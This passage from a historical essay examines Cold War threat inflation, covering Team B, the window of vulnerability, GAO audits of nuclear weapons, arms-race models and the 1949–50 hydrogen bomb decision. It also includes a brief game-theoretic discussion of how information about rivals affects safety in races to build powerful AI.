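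The panel's defenders have a reasonable case on other points. Analysts had forecast too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s and doubled their estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976, so it made sense to let outsiders examine their assumptions. Pipes said in 2003 that later evidence had completely vindicated his claim that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees that Team B made mistakes but says Russian sources show it was right on the key issues.

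Political scientist Richard Betts, who judged the agencies' record generally good, thinks the two sides were answering different questions. One was how the Soviets would fight if war came. Their plans called for an offensive, as Team B emphasized and almost nobody denied. The other was whether Soviet leaders would choose to start a war, and on that there was much more evidence of caution. In 1988 CIA analysts reviewed Soviet military debates and concluded that Soviet leaders had come to believe they could not win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense, even by striking first. The analysts also calculated that the American ability to retaliate had grown during the 1970s, when Team B expected the balance to tip toward Moscow.

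The argument over Soviet civil defense shows that having a program is different from having a capability. Team B saw Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as part of a strategy for surviving nuclear war. CIA analysts then estimated that an American attack would promptly kill about 85 million Soviet citizens with little or no preparation, 60 million if city shelters were full, and 15 million if the government had also evacuated the cities. The lowest figure assumed that Moscow had time to empty its cities without alerting Washington. The analysts concluded that the program would not encourage Soviet leaders to run a high risk of war, but the military intelligence chiefs still thought it would strengthen Soviet resolve in a crisis.

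The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978. It supported competing analyses in principle but criticized choosing panelists from one end of the range of opinion. Senators disagreed over the report, and some sided with Team B.

Scholars also disagree about how much the exercise changed the official estimates. Joshua Rovner, who studies the politics of intelligence, thinks it strongly influenced the December 1976 estimate. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, though it encouraged the military intelligence chiefs, who wrote in a dissent to that estimate that the Soviet Union sought "a dominant position in the world".

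Team B's conclusions quickly leaked to the press, but spending did not immediately increase. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, finds that President Carter's first three defense appropriations essentially kept pace with inflation. If Team B affected the budget, it probably did so slowly, by influencing the public and the next election.

### The window of vulnerability and the Reagan build-up

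The "window of vulnerability" was the period in which the Soviet Union would supposedly have enough accurate warheads to destroy most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. The agencies kept changing its date. Their 1973 estimate predicted a high threat to Minuteman by 1982, and in late 1974 they gave a range of 1981 to 1985. In 1978 they moved the date to 1980 or 1981. In the estimate for 1984–85 they postponed it ten years, to the early 1990s.

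A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1993) credited Team B with shaping the idea of a window of vulnerability. Garthoff gives more weight to Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which went better than expected and led analysts to overrate the missiles' accuracy until 1983. He considers the 1978 date an honest error. But people who warned of the window often left out that American submarines and bombers could still retaliate, which the estimators had pointed out since 1973. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft made the same point, using the older and more alarming estimates. It still recommended putting 100 new MX missiles, later named Peacekeeper, in the existing silos.

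Large spending increases began before Ronald Reagan took office. Carter proposed a rise of almost 5 percent after inflation for fiscal 1981, and six weeks before the 1980 election the House of Representatives voted for nearly twice that. In March 1981 the Reagan administration requested $222 billion for fiscal 1982, $26 billion more than Carter had requested in January. The Heritage Foundation's *What Price Defense?* (1982), which supported the build-up, put the five-year plan at $1.36 trillion. Defense appropriations rose by 40 percent after inflation during Reagan's first five years.

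Events in Iran and Afghanistan explain the timing of the spending increase better than the threat estimates do. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month. In the first half of 1980, the share of Americans who wanted more defense spending rose far above the share who wanted less, and the gap stayed at about 40 percentage points through the campaign. Bartels cites an analysis in which defense spending contributed 7.6 points to Reagan's margin of victory, compared with 3.2 points for five domestic issues together. A Heritage Foundation author also said voters had been reacting to Afghanistan and the Soviet arms build-up.

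Public opinion had started to change earlier, however. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) reports that by 1978 more Americans thought the country was spending too little on defense than too much. Warnings about Soviet forces may have contributed to this shift, but so may Soviet involvement in Angola and Ethiopia.

Events in Iran and Afghanistan also cannot explain why the government bought so many nuclear weapons. Helicopter failures ended the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, and new bombers and missiles would not have helped. The case for those weapons came from estimates of Soviet missiles and air defenses. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, accepted this reasoning in its August 1981 report *Deterrence in the 1980s Will Require Improved Capabilities in U.S. Forces*, which used the growing Soviet threat to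 determine what qualities American nuclear forces would need.

The Defense Department also made its case directly to the public in *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet published in 1981 and every year from 1983 to 1990. The department selected the intelligence in it to emphasize the danger. Garthoff objects that the booklet gave readers too little sense of American and allied strength. CIA analysts and some members of Congress wanted comparisons between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. William Casey, the CIA director, and his deputy Robert Gates were slow to provide them, so in the early 1980s Congress and the public mostly saw the United States compared with the Soviet Union alone.

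CIA analysts failed to get their own doubts into the estimates. In April 1986 Douglas MacEachin, head of the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis, sent his superior, Richard Kerr, a memorandum about the yearly overestimates. His proposed footnote on the problem did not get into that year's estimate, so officials who read the estimate would not have learned from it that the CIA's own specialists thought the totals were too high. A year earlier, analysts had also failed to get a caution about the burden of military spending on the Soviet economy into another estimate. Air Force intelligence, by contrast, had been recording its more alarming view in footnotes since 1960.

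### What the auditors found

In April 1990 the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked the GAO to assess the nuclear weapons programs of the Carter, Reagan and Bush administrations. Chelimsky (1993) summarized the eight resulting classified reports for a Senate committee in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*. The GAO compared existing and proposed bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles, which make up the triad, on seven measures, including accuracy, reliability and the chance of surviving an attack. It also calculated what each weapon would cost over thirty years. It found that the Defense Department had made no such comparison for at least three decades. The programs studied would cost about $350 billion over their lifetimes.

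The auditors found that officials had overstated the window of vulnerability in three ways:

1. They ignored the submarines and bombers that would deter an attack on the silos.
2. They used only the highest estimates of Soviet accuracy, explosive power and reliability, and discounted uncertainties that only a war could resolve.
3. They ignored the American warning systems that would detect an incoming attack in time for a response.

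The first and third points were known at the time, so leaving them out was threat inflation under the definition used here. The second came from adding a margin of safety at every step. The auditors' finding about bombers depends more on hindsight. They found that the agencies' estimates from 1972 to 1991 had overstated the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defenses. The Soviet Union never deployed the defenses that the B-2 stealth bomber was meant to evade. Twenty B-2s would cost $44.4 billion, and each warhead they delivered would cost two and a half to five times as much as one delivered by a Trident submarine with the new D-5 missile.

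Officials had warned that the Soviets might make a breakthrough in detecting submarines, and had often used this supposed danger as a reason to buy new bombers and land-based missiles as a hedge. The auditors found no current or foreseeable technology that could reliably locate even one submerged American missile submarine.

The Defense Department replied that old projections always differ from later ones. Chelimsky answered that random errors would go in both directions, but the department's threat projections were "rarely if ever understated". That pattern rules out random error, but it does not prove bad faith, since the department could have deliberately overstated threats as a precaution.

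The auditors' findings about American weapons are harder to explain as caution. They found that the department had often inflated the performance of newer weapons, including the B-1B bomber and the Peacekeeper missile, while consistently understating that of existing B-52 bombers and missile submarines. GAO's *Triad Summary* noted that the B-52s had used only half of their structural life. A cautious planner would doubt new, little-tested weapons. Overrating both the threat and the newer weapons makes sense as a way of selling those weapons. *Reflections on the GAO report on the nuclear triad* (Hafemeister, 1997) concluded that such exaggerations had strengthened the psychological side of the Cold War at the expense of logic.

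The auditors did not show that accurate estimates would have stopped the programs. President George H. W. Bush cut the planned B-2 force from 75 to 20 and canceled two mobile missile programs, as early drafts of the reports had suggested. But the Soviet threat was disappearing at the time, so the reports may have had little influence on his decisions. The Defense Department refused to give the auditors data they needed to judge the reliability of the Peacekeeper's warhead.

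### What the statistical studies measured

Many early studies by political scientists found little sign that the United States reacted to Soviet military spending, although officials routinely gave it as the reason for increases. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) tried to resolve this discrepancy with a model that followed the budget through several stages of decision and included a new estimate of Soviet spending and a measure of public opinion. They concluded that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction was directly responsible for "a very substantial portion" of the American increases after 1978.

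Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, used polls to test whether changes in public opinion led to changes in military spending, controlling for other influences. They found that opinion had a consistent effect, which was smaller than that of Soviet military spending or the gap between Soviet and American spending, but larger than that of the federal deficit or hostile Soviet behavior toward the United States. They also tested whether the government systematically manipulated public opinion and found no evidence that it did.

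Bartels studied the fiscal 1982 budget in more detail. He combined the votes of 108 House members on three defense measures with a 1980 survey of voters in their districts. The survey asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing defense spending to greatly increasing it, and the average answer favored an increase in 107 of the districts. Representatives preferred a total defense budget almost $13 billion larger for each additional point in their district's average. Bartels estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the appropriation. Less than $1 billion of this came from special political circumstances such as close races, so even representatives in safe seats were following opinion.

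Bartels's $13 billion estimate is imprecise. He had only about 19 respondents per district, and his standard error implies that the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.5 billion to $24 billion.

Spending also affects opinion. *Representing Defense*, a study of five democracies, found that the public wants less defense spending after it has recently gone up and more after it has gone down. American polls fit this pattern. In 1980 the share of people who wanted more defense spending was 47 points larger than the share who wanted less, but by 1982 it was 5 points smaller.

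If the government reacted to estimates of Soviet spending, it must also have reacted to the mistakes in them. The CIA overestimated the growth in Soviet spending after 1976, putting it at 30 percent over six years when it was 13 percent, so more than half of the apparent growth was an error. If Ostrom and Marra's figures for Soviet spending contained the same error, and if the government responded in proportion to the growth it saw, then more than half of that response was to growth that had not happened.

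That calculation is only suggestive. A study that uses the CIA's later, corrected figures will misjudge what officials were reacting to in 1980, when they had only the earlier ones. There are also few annual budgets to compare, and the effects of Soviet spending estimates and American opinion are hard to separate because the estimates, American support for military spending and American budgets all rose together in the late 1970s. Even a strong link between estimates and budgets cannot show whether officials believed the estimates or simply found them useful.

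Estimates can also affect the budget through public opinion, which makes their influence harder to measure. If Team B's leaked conclusions or *Soviet Military Power* frightened voters, and their representatives then voted for more money, part of the estimates' effect will show up as an effect of opinion in a model that includes both. Hartley and Russett's result makes it less likely that the government regularly steered opinion, but a test for systematic manipulation could easily miss the effect of a single leak.

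A better test is what happened when an estimate changed suddenly. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in both the Carter and Reagan administrations cited the rapid growth of Soviet military spending as a reason for the US to spend more. After the CIA lowered its estimate of that growth and told Congress in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning it. US military purchases, adjusted for inflation, kept rising until 1987. Their growth slowed after 1982, but the public had already stopped wanting increases by then, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the corrected estimate made any difference.

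## Did one side's worst case set off the other side's build-up?

A government that arms against an exaggerated threat wastes money. It does more serious harm if its rival sees the new weapons and builds more of its own, because the real threat then moves closer to the exaggerated one. Action-reaction is the claim that each side arms in response to what it believes the other is building. If the Cold War worked this way, the harm done by high American estimates went far beyond the money Congress spent on weapons.

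### McNamara's argument

McNamara gave the claim its best-known form on 18 September 1967, in the San Francisco speech that announced the Sentinel missile defense. He attributed his earlier caution about missile defense to a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's archive summary of the speech, *18 September 1967*. He said that if the United States built a heavy nationwide defense, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. He had lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on the same subject over lunch at a summit that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

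In the same *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara told Americans that their security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" about an enemy's capabilities and intentions. If both governments follow that rule, each prepares for a larger force than the other plans to build, and each then sees the other's preparations. McNamara recognized this. He admitted that the United States had built more than it needed as insurance against a Soviet build-up, and said that with better information it could have built a smaller arsenal. US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, though he estimated that 400 would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

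His own record does not quite support that explanation. By September 1961 he had a roughly accurate count of Soviet missiles, and he recommended 1,000 Minutemen anyway.

Garthoff finds the same problem in the intelligence estimates. The estimators treated Soviet intentions and forces as fixed, even if hard to measure. They almost never considered that their own estimates, by shaping American forces, could change the threat they were assessing. He thinks they missed this partly because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive, and a government bent on attack would build up its forces without being provoked.

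### Adding overestimates to Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, expressed action-reaction as a pair of equations between the world wars. The version below adds the factors (1 + m) and (1 + n), which Richardson did not use, to represent overestimates:

dx/dt = k(1 + m)y − ax + g

dy/dt = l(1 + n)x − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of two countries, X and Y. Each year X adds k times the arms it believes Y has. It also loses a fraction a of its own arms, because weapons wear out and taxpayers object to the cost, and adds a fixed amount g for what Richardson called grievance, which here covers every motive except the rival's current forces. If m is 0.5, X believes Y has 50% more arms than it really has. The corresponding terms for Y are l, b, h and n.

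Suppose the reaction is 0.6, the decay is 1 and the grievance is 10 on each side. With accurate estimates, forces stop changing when x = 0.6y + 10 and y = 0.6x + 10, so both countries settle at 25. If X overestimates Y's forces by half, its reaction rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Then x = 0.9y + 10, and substituting for y gives x = 0.54x + 19. X settles at about 41 and Y at about 35.

| Who overestimates | X settles at | Y settles at |
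|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 |
| X, by half | 41 | 35 |
| Both, by half | 100 | 100 |
| Both, by 70 percent | Never settles | Never settles |

In general, forces settle only if the product of the two reactions, including the overestimates, is less than the product of the two decay rates. Exaggeration is therefore much more dangerous when both countries do it. In this example, the race loses its resting point once both exaggerate by 67 percent, whereas one country exaggerating alone can do so by almost 178 percent before that happens.

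The second row also shows why it is hard to judge an old estimate by comparing it with the outcome. At the start, X estimates Y's force at 37.5 when it is really 25. Y estimates X's force correctly and wants no race, but it responds to X's extra weapons and ends at 35. A historian who compared the original estimate with Y's eventual force would find the estimate only 8 percent too high.

A dangerous race can also look mild for years. If both countries overestimate by half, they are heading for 100 but take about seven years to get halfway there from 25.

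This depends on how strongly the other side reacts. Suppose Y's reaction is only 0.1 and its grievance is 22.5, so that both countries still settle at 25 when estimates are accurate. If X overestimates Y by half, X settles at 33 and Y at about 26. X has wasted money but hardly made the threat worse. The historical question is which version of Y the Soviet Union more closely resembled.

Richardson's equations leave out deterrence, so a country in them never decides that its rival is too strong to challenge. They also imply that underestimating a rival slows an arms race. That may be true of weapons totals, but buying fewer weapons does not make a government safer when it has underestimated an enemy preparing to attack.

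### What the government's own historians found

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger commissioned a secret history in 1974 to find out how the two countries had influenced each other. Ernest May, a Harvard historian, John Steinbruner, a political scientist, and Thomas Wolfe of RAND finished the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition* in March 1981. It ran to more than a thousand pages, covered 1945 to 1972, and examined whether each government had imitated the other, defended itself or pursued aims of its own. The Pentagon planned an unclassified version but never published one.

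The historians found that neither country had developed its strategic forces only in direct and immediate reaction to the other, and described "complex patterns of mutual influence." *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) summarizes the responses as selective and slow, shaped by each country's military traditions, organizations, budgets and technology.

Opponents of the action-reaction theory often cite this conclusion, but the same passage also dismisses the idea of "inexorable Soviet designs", and a slow, selective reaction is still a reaction. The history also contains evidence of exaggeration. William Burr, who edited excerpts for the National Security Archive, notes its finding that early statements about the Soviet threat were often based less on evidence than on "fear of what they might do". The historians also did not regard the American build-up of 1950 as wholly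 defensive.

The account of the Soviet side is weaker. Without access to Soviet archives, May and his colleagues relied partly on American intelligence about Soviet aims, including the kind of estimate whose effects they were studying. If analysts had assumed that Soviet programs were not responses to American ones, the historians could have adopted the same assumption.

RAND analysts Fritz Ermarth and Wolfe had begun a classified study of the question in the late 1960s and finished it in 1973. They found that reactions were sporadic and sluggish, and so varied that "no general theory or model of interaction covers them satisfactorily". Andrew Marshall, also at RAND, wrote in 1972 that he could find no spiral in total military budgets or in spending on strategic forces, and complained that the public debate contained almost no data. He was hardly neutral, since he also recommended publishing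 a history of the competition so that the field would not be left to "arms control enthusiasts".

Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus traced the heavy Soviet investment in air defense and shorter-range nuclear weapons to the German invasion (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024), which explains those choices better than imitation of the United States does. The Soviet Union had a separate and powerful air defense service, and its ground forces, which controlled the missiles at first, had little interest in striking across oceans. This would explain why the agencies underestimated so many of the weapons aimed at Europe.

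### What former Soviet officials said

The best evidence about the Soviet side comes from interviews that John Hines, a former American army officer and defense analyst, began in Moscow in 1990. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) draws on his conversations with generals, missile engineers, factory managers and Communist Party staff. Hines had worked among American analysts in the 1980s, when most thought Soviet leaders were planning for aggression and a minority thought the Soviets were responding defensively to NATO. He expected the interviews to show which group was right, but they undercut both views.

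He concluded that Soviet forces were "relatively unresponsive" to American actions. The Soviet Union did respond to new technology. It hurried to develop MIRVs after the United States did, and it built a space shuttle, over the Defense Ministry's objections, because it wrongly believed the American one was a military system. But the number of weapons depended mainly on the ministries that ran the arms factories. Their managers wanted steady production, and Leonid Brezhnev, who had come up through the defense industry, disliked refusing anyone. At one point the Soviet Union had 12 ICBM programs in development. Some factories kept making obsolete tanks while others made their replacements. One general recalled that when Dmitri Ustinov, the most powerful of the industrialists, became defense minister in 1976, the military felt that it "had been taken over by the enemy".

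American analysts had believed that the Pentagon ordered weapons to suit a war plan and assumed that the Soviet general staff did the same, so they took large numbers of weapons as a sign of aggressive intentions. Team B had also inferred aggressive intentions from the scale of the Soviet build-up.

The interviews also show Soviet worst-case thinking. Virtually every Soviet official Hines interviewed said he had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They cited its accurate multiple warheads and its refusal to promise that it would not use nuclear weapons first. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected. The officers concluded that the missiles must be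 meant for use before an attack could destroy them. Americans who worried about the same silos had thought their vulnerability invited a Soviet attack.

Soviet fear had some basis, because the American nuclear war plan included an option to strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Soviet estimates of American industry were more extreme. One official who worked on them recalled a forecast that a mobilized United States could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

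According to General Andrian Danilevich, a senior staff officer, the Soviet Union tried to get ahead in ICBMs because its leaders thought the United States meant to keep its lead, and that falling short would leave them dangerously behind. This is a plain case of action and reaction, which fits poorly with the finding about factories, but probably both mattered. A minister who wanted to keep a missile plant open could justify it to the Politburo by pointing to American forces. In Richardson's equations, the Soviet Union had a large grievance and a modest reaction, and the reaction was stronger for technology than for numbers.

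Hines acknowledged that his subjects were recalling events from decades earlier, that some had careers to defend, and that he could get almost no Soviet documents from after 1963 to check their accounts. Soldiers had an obvious motive for blaming industrialists, although some industrialists told him a similar story. Marshall, who by then directed the Pentagon office that sponsored the research, was not entirely persuaded that industry had set the size of the force.

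### Missile defenses and multiple warheads

MIRVs are the clearest example of one side's worst-case forecast adding to the threat it later faced. American officials justified them largely as a way to overwhelm the thousands of Soviet missile interceptors that intelligence agencies had wrongly forecast. The Soviet Union copied them, and American officials then argued that Soviet MIRVs had opened a "window of vulnerability", which they used to make the case for the MX missile.

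The overestimate was only one of the causes. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) shows that weapons designers, both services and the planners who chose targets all had their own reasons for wanting the warheads. That helps explain why the program survived the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, which removed its main public justification. Soviet engineers might have developed MIRVs without an American example, though probably later.

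The cause of the Soviet ICBM build-up of the late 1960s is harder to determine, because the launcher totals alone are consistent with either a slow reaction or an independent plan. Critics of the action-reaction model emphasize that the Soviet Union kept building after the United States had stopped. But missiles take years to design and build, so many of the launchers that appeared after 1965 could have been a delayed response to Kennedy's program of 1961.

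### Does restraint produce restraint?

David Trachtenberg, Michaela Dodge and Keith Payne, defense specialists who favor nuclear modernization, made the fullest recent case against the theory in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021). They accept that the two countries influenced each other but reject the claim that American programs drive the race and American restraint would end it. They found no case in which restraint had brought restraint in return, and quoted Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

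Brown was describing Soviet military spending to Congress in 1979, before the CIA corrected its figures. According to the corrected figures, Soviet weapons purchases had nearly stopped growing just as the long decline in American purchases ended. This timing undercuts Brown's epigram, though it does not prove that Soviet leaders were rewarding American restraint.

The critics have a stronger case on the 1972 treaty. Payne (2021) cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, who recalled that limiting missile defenses freed money for the next generation of missiles with MIRVs. This disappointed Americans who had expected the treaty to stop the offensive build-up. But it does not refute McNamara's 1967 prediction that a heavy American defense would provoke more Soviet missiles, because the United States never built such a defense.

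The critics' claim that American programs were responses to Soviet ones also implies that the theory is right about the American side. Trachtenberg and colleagues also relied on interviews with former American officials, who could speak with authority about Washington's motives but only at second hand about Moscow's.

In 1949 a committee of American scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union might hold back too. Truman overruled them in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that American restraint would have changed nothing. In his view, Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken a pause as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness to exploit.

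Sakharov was a junior scientist at the time and was inferring what Stalin would have done. But he had no wish to excuse either government, and Soviet work on the bomb had begun before Truman's decision. His account still leaves open whether the United States needed to hurry. Herbert York, a weapons physicist, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited safely, because it had powerful fission bombs and could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. His argument suggests that restraint by one side may be safe even when the rival does not return it.

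### Biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons program is the hardest case for anyone who expects one side's restraint to encourage the other's. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Both countries signed a convention banning the weapons in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Meanwhile, the Soviet government was greatly expanding its own program, much of it under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

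Western intelligence largely missed the Soviet biological weapons program. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they had little idea of the program's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Analysts usually leaned toward the worst case, but they underestimated this program. They could count missile silos in satellite images, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

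The Soviet Union built up its biological weapons program partly for internal reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, persuaded Soviet leaders that the new genetics had military uses, and the program brought money to a science that Soviet ideology had damaged. But many people in the program also thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he believed in a hidden American program until he toured the American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

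American deception may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret biological weapons program. Garthoff wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that such a program continued after Nixon publicly renounced the weapons. If he is right, Soviet planners would have been reacting to a worst case based partly on false American intelligence.

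How much this mattered is in dispute. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the most detailed history of the Soviet program, could not show that the false reports drove the decision to expand. Soviet leaders had other reasons, and they may have wanted a monopoly once the United States had given up its program. Suspicion cannot excuse the Soviet program, since Moscow had signed the ban. Whatever the Soviet motive, Nixon's restraint did not lead Moscow to hold back. The ban did not provide for inspections, so neither government could reliably show that it had stopped.

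### Would better intelligence calm a race?

McNamara believed that the United States would have built less if it had had better information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) found that more information can make a race more dangerous. It models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its system does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

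In this example, two teams each have a skill equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each chooses care of 1/(2e), up to the maximum of 1. If both know both, the leader chooses care equal to its lead divided by e, because with any more, the follower would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads.

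| Enmity (e) | Neither team knows anyone's skill | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |

Knowing the size of the lead raises the chance of disaster on average, because rivals often turn out to be close. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90 percent with a known lead of 0.1 and 20 percent with a known lead of 0.8. Knowing the lead is safer than not knowing it only when the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens one time in four.

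Later models have qualified the result. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, depending on the kind of contest. The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that the expected length of the race also matters, because unsafe behavior is most tempting when a team could win soon. A commentary published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes how governments can also arm mistakenly. They see other states arming, assume those states have good reasons, and arm as well, even though each has private evidence that it need not.

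Armstrong and his colleagues compared teams that know their rivals' skill with teams that know only the true range of possible skill and do not exaggerate their rivals'. Cold War governments, by contrast, filled the gaps in their knowledge with worst cases. In the model, a leading team whose true lead is 0.8 but who believes it is 0.1 takes far less care than its lead allows, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 percent to 90 percent. Accurate intelligence would remove that danger, as satellite photographs in 1961 ended the belief in a missile gap. But it would increase the danger if it showed two hostile rivals that they were nearly level.

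## When did warnings of catastrophe lead to restraint?

Cold War officials also heard warnings that a weapon would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. A government that believes this has a reason to stop building the weapon, provided that its rival stops too, whereas the obvious response to a rival's lead is to build.

Suppose a government gains G if both countries go without a weapon and loses L if it alone goes without, in each case compared with both having it. Let p be the chance that the rival will build the weapon regardless. Holding back is the better choice if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently if p is less than G/(G + L). If L is four times G, the government should hold back only when it puts that chance below one in five. A warning that the weapon is more terrible than anyone thought raises G, because a world without it is worth more, but it also raises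 L, because facing it alone is worse. If both double, the threshold stays at one in five. Restraint then becomes more attractive only if something reduces L or p, such as a reliable way to catch a rival cheating, or other weapons that would deter the rival anyway.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that produced American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists whether to start a crash program for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium. Eight members of the committee, including its chair, Robert Oppenheimer, met in late October. They put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but none endorsed the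 program (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

James Conant, the president of Harvard, was the strongest opponent among the six members who wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The six wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi were just as appalled, but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge to renounce it, and thought American instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Both groups argued, in effect, that L was small, because the United States could retaliate effectively with its atomic bombs if the Soviet Union used a Super.

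Another member, Caltech president Lee DuBridge, estimated how much the Super would add. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use as much material and reactor time as about eight atomic bombs, so thirty atomic bombs would need nearly four times as much. After allowing for further costs, he put the Super's advantage at two or three times, according to *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' debate (Galison and Bernstein 1989).

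The advisers had called the Super both uniquely terrible and militarily unimportant. In a letter of November 1949, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, Senator Brien McMahon attacked this as a contradiction. He calculated that it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one large Super might destroy. He argued that an attacker could use a few Supers on the biggest cities and save its atomic bombs for the air bases the other side would use to retaliate. He wrote that "catastrophe becomes all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the Super first.

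Two days after his letter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable". Lewis Strauss (1949), one of the five atomic energy commissioners, doubted in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds.

McMahon had found a real inconsistency, but he had no evidence of how far Soviet work had gone, and with "all but certain" he presented a worst case as a forecast. He also wrote that the Soviet atomic bomb had arrived three years early. It was three years ahead of the intelligence estimates, but most American atomic scientists had said in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, and its first test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, as Herbert York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

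Three of the commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, agreed with the scientists. In their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), they predicted that two rival programs would intensify the arms race. By late January two of the three were wavering. The Joint Chiefs, the defense secretary and most of McMahon's committee wanted the bomb. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman trusted, had asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved the project in a seven-minute meeting. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

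The advisers could not answer Acheson's question. They could show that the weapon was terrible, but not that Stalin would hold back, and Fermi and Rabi had conceded that the decision might depend on what he did. Strauss and Gordon Dean, the two commissioners who favored the bomb, had suggested the intermediate option of secretly approaching Moscow first, but Truman did not try it.

Many of the scientists blamed secrecy, because Truman had barred government employees and advisers from discussing the bomb. Polls reported by Galison and Bernstein only partly support this view. Around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of seeking the bomb and 18 percent did not. By March, 68 percent wanted the government to seek international control before going ahead, but more than three-fifths expected that effort to fail. Open debate might have led to negotiations, but probably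 not to giving up the bomb.

The day after his announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer thought Fuchs could have revealed little about the Super because there had been little to reveal. Other officials assumed the worst, and on 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the Super, though nobody yet knew whether it would work. A later memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, urged speed because the Russians "may be as far along as we are".

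The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union. York thought the country could safely have waited. He estimated that if it had, then in the worst plausible case the Soviet test would still have come in November 1955 and the American one between September 1955 and April 1956. A Soviet lead of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a stockpile takes years. This is consistent with Sakharov's view that Stalin would have ignored American restraint, and with an essay in The New York Review of Books that finds no evidence of Soviet hesitation. McMahon was probably right that the Soviet Union would build the bomb, but its getting there first probably would not have been the catastrophe he predicted.

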